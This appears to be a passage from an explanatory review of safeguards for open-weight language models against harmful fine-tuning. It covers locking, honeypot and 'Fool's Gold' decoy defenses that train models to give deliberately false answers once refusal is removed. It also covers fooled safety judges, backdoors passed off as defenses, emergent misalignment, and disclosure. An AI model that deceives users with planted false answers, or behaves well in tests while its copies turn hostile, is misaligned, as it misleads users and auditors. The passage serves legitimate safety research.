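Developers fine-tune open-weight models for harmless purposes such as summarizing legal documents, and locking defenses place the same burden on them as on attackers. Sakamoto and colleagues openly accept this. A lock that covers every subject prevents attackers from avoiding the burden through their choice of data, but harmless users can't avoid it either.

With the measured 6.4-fold increase in computation, a ten-hour job would take at least 64 hours on the same machine, assuming equally efficient software. The locked model also never matched the unlocked model's best result, so developers who need that quality might not get it however much computation they use. Many small developers save money by training a small add-on instead of the whole model, but this did not close the gap between the locked and unlocked models.

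SpecDef is equally indiscriminate, though Rosati and colleagues suggest that later versions might slow training only on particular kinds of data. This would spare most legitimate developers, but attackers could look for harmful data the defense does not detect.

Some legitimate developers would benefit from more resistant safeguards. A company that accidentally weakens refusal while fine-tuning may unknowingly release a product that is less safe than the original model. Methods that hold safety-related weights fixed may reduce this risk with fewer side effects than locking the model against fine-tuning.

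A different concern with Fool's Gold is that harmless fine-tuning might trigger the false answers. If fine-tuning accidentally weakens refusal, it might also move the model toward the state in which it was trained to give them. Russinovich did not test this. He fine-tuned a defended model on harmless data only after an attack had removed its refusal, and never fine-tuned the released version for an ordinary purpose.

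When he got past Qwen3-14B's refusals with prompts alone, the false answers did not appear, so a loss of refusal is not enough to trigger them. But when he trained the released model to comply with harmful requests, without first editing out refusal, more than half of its answers were fatally flawed. Training can therefore trigger the false answers, at least when the goal is compliance. Harmless fine-tuning falls somewhere between these cases, so a developer should test it before release by fine-tuning the defended model on several ordinary tasks and checking its answers for accuracy.

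People who fine-tune an already modified copy have clearer reason for concern. When Russinovich trained the attacked model on correct, harmless answers, its hedged replies to laboratory questions tended to become specific and wrong. A developer who chose such a copy because it rarely refuses could make its errors more convincing while trying to improve it.

### Researchers and auditors

Decoys require developers to keep the base model and earlier checkpoints private, which would prevent some research into how safeguards work. For example, Hossain and colleagues compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions, and found signs that this training affected resistance to tampering in opposite directions in the Llama-3 and Qwen3 families. They could make the comparison only because Meta and Alibaba had published both versions.

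Locking is less of an obstacle for legitimate users. Sakamoto and colleagues point out that anyone can still inspect, audit and run a locked model on their own hardware. However, locking would also make fine-tuning harder for auditors who use it to test a model's safeguards, as Tse and colleagues' framework requires.

Decoys can also make safety scores hard to interpret. Simko and colleagues attacked Qwen3-8B, protected by Circuit Breakers, through the numerical form of its prompts. Adding honeypots reduced the attack's success rate from 50.0% to 14.6% as scored by the automated judge HarmBench, but raised it from 73.2% to 95.1% as scored by WildGuard. An auditor using only one of these judges could therefore conclude either that the honeypots helped or that they made the model less safe, depending on the judge. The judges' verdicts also correlated less on honeypots than on ordinary harmful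 answers, averaging 0.37 compared with 0.57.

Harmfulness scores can be misleading even when a model contains no decoys. When Hossain and colleagues stopped excluding models that an attack had badly damaged, some of those models appeared very harmful but may have lost the abilities that would make them useful to an attacker. Auditors therefore need to measure correctness and general ability as well as compliance.

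An auditor may instead want to know what a model could do without its safeguards. If the auditor removed refusal and graded the model's written answers, Fool's Gold could make the model seem less capable than it is. Multiple-choice tests could partly solve this problem, because Russinovich found no meaningful fall in the defended models' scores on a standard test of hazardous knowledge. But recognizing a right answer is easier than writing a working procedure, so these tests cannot fully replace grading written answers.

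An auditor who found the planted behavior could not tell from the behavior alone whether it was a defense meant to protect the public or a backdoor meant to sabotage the model's users. If such defenses became common, a malicious developer could pass off a backdoor as one of them. Russinovich acknowledges that others could misuse his method to plant misleading behavior, and has published ways to detect and measure it.

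### The risk of wider misalignment

Training a model to mislead people in one area might make it behave badly in others. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and Simko and colleagues list it among the unresolved concerns about training models to fool safety judges. They cite *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, by Betley, Warncke and colleagues (*Nature*, January 2026).

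Fool's Gold could plausibly have this effect. It trains a model to give confident, damaging advice on a narrow range of subjects, and the false answers have already spread to harms outside that range. Honeypot training seems less likely to have it, because it penalizes useless answers as well as harmful ones and truthfulness scores mostly did not drop.

None of these results directly measures misalignment. A model might answer laboratory questions correctly and still manipulate its users or encourage dangerous behavior in an unrelated conversation. Russinovich reports no test for such behavior in Fool's Gold. A convincing test would have to examine the model both before and after an attack, because the training ties the false answers to the attacked state. Otherwise, a developer could release a model that behaves well in every test but whose modified copies are hostile as well as unreliable.

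### The case for disclosure

The argument for telling the public about decoys is largely about consent. Someone who removes a model's safeguards to get help with a weapon has a weak claim to honest answers, but a person who downloads an already modified copy to write a novel has a much stronger one and may not know that the original contained decoys. Russinovich wants a notice with any release, but it would reach only people who read it. He also asks for a provenance signal, a mark of where a copy came from. To help people who never see the original page, that mark would have to survive editing and re-uploading.

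Users also need to know when a model has been altered with DDO, even though DDO plants no false answers. If a hosting site applied it to other people's models without disclosing it, users would blame the original developer for any new refusals, and researchers who downloaded the model by name would unknowingly study an altered version. A label on the file would prevent both problems.

Secrecy could also damage trust in the unmodified model. Users who discovered that a developer had secretly trained it to lie under some conditions would have reason to wonder whether it also lied under others. The results for gpt-oss-20b suggest that some of this doubt would be justified.

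Announcing a defense does little harm if it holds against an attacker who knows the method. Muhamed and colleagues, Russinovich, and Sakamoto and colleagues already assume such an attacker, following Kerckhoffs's principle. A developer might argue that a trap works best when nobody expects it, but a defense that fails once the attacker knows the method is unlikely to protect anyone for long.

Disclosure still has a drawback on models such as Qwen3.5-27B, where it would prompt attackers to compare answers. But a developer's notice could warn that modified copies may give false answers about certain hazards, and leave out the false values themselves. A novelist who reads the notice can go back to the original model for most questions, while the original would still refuse an attacker.
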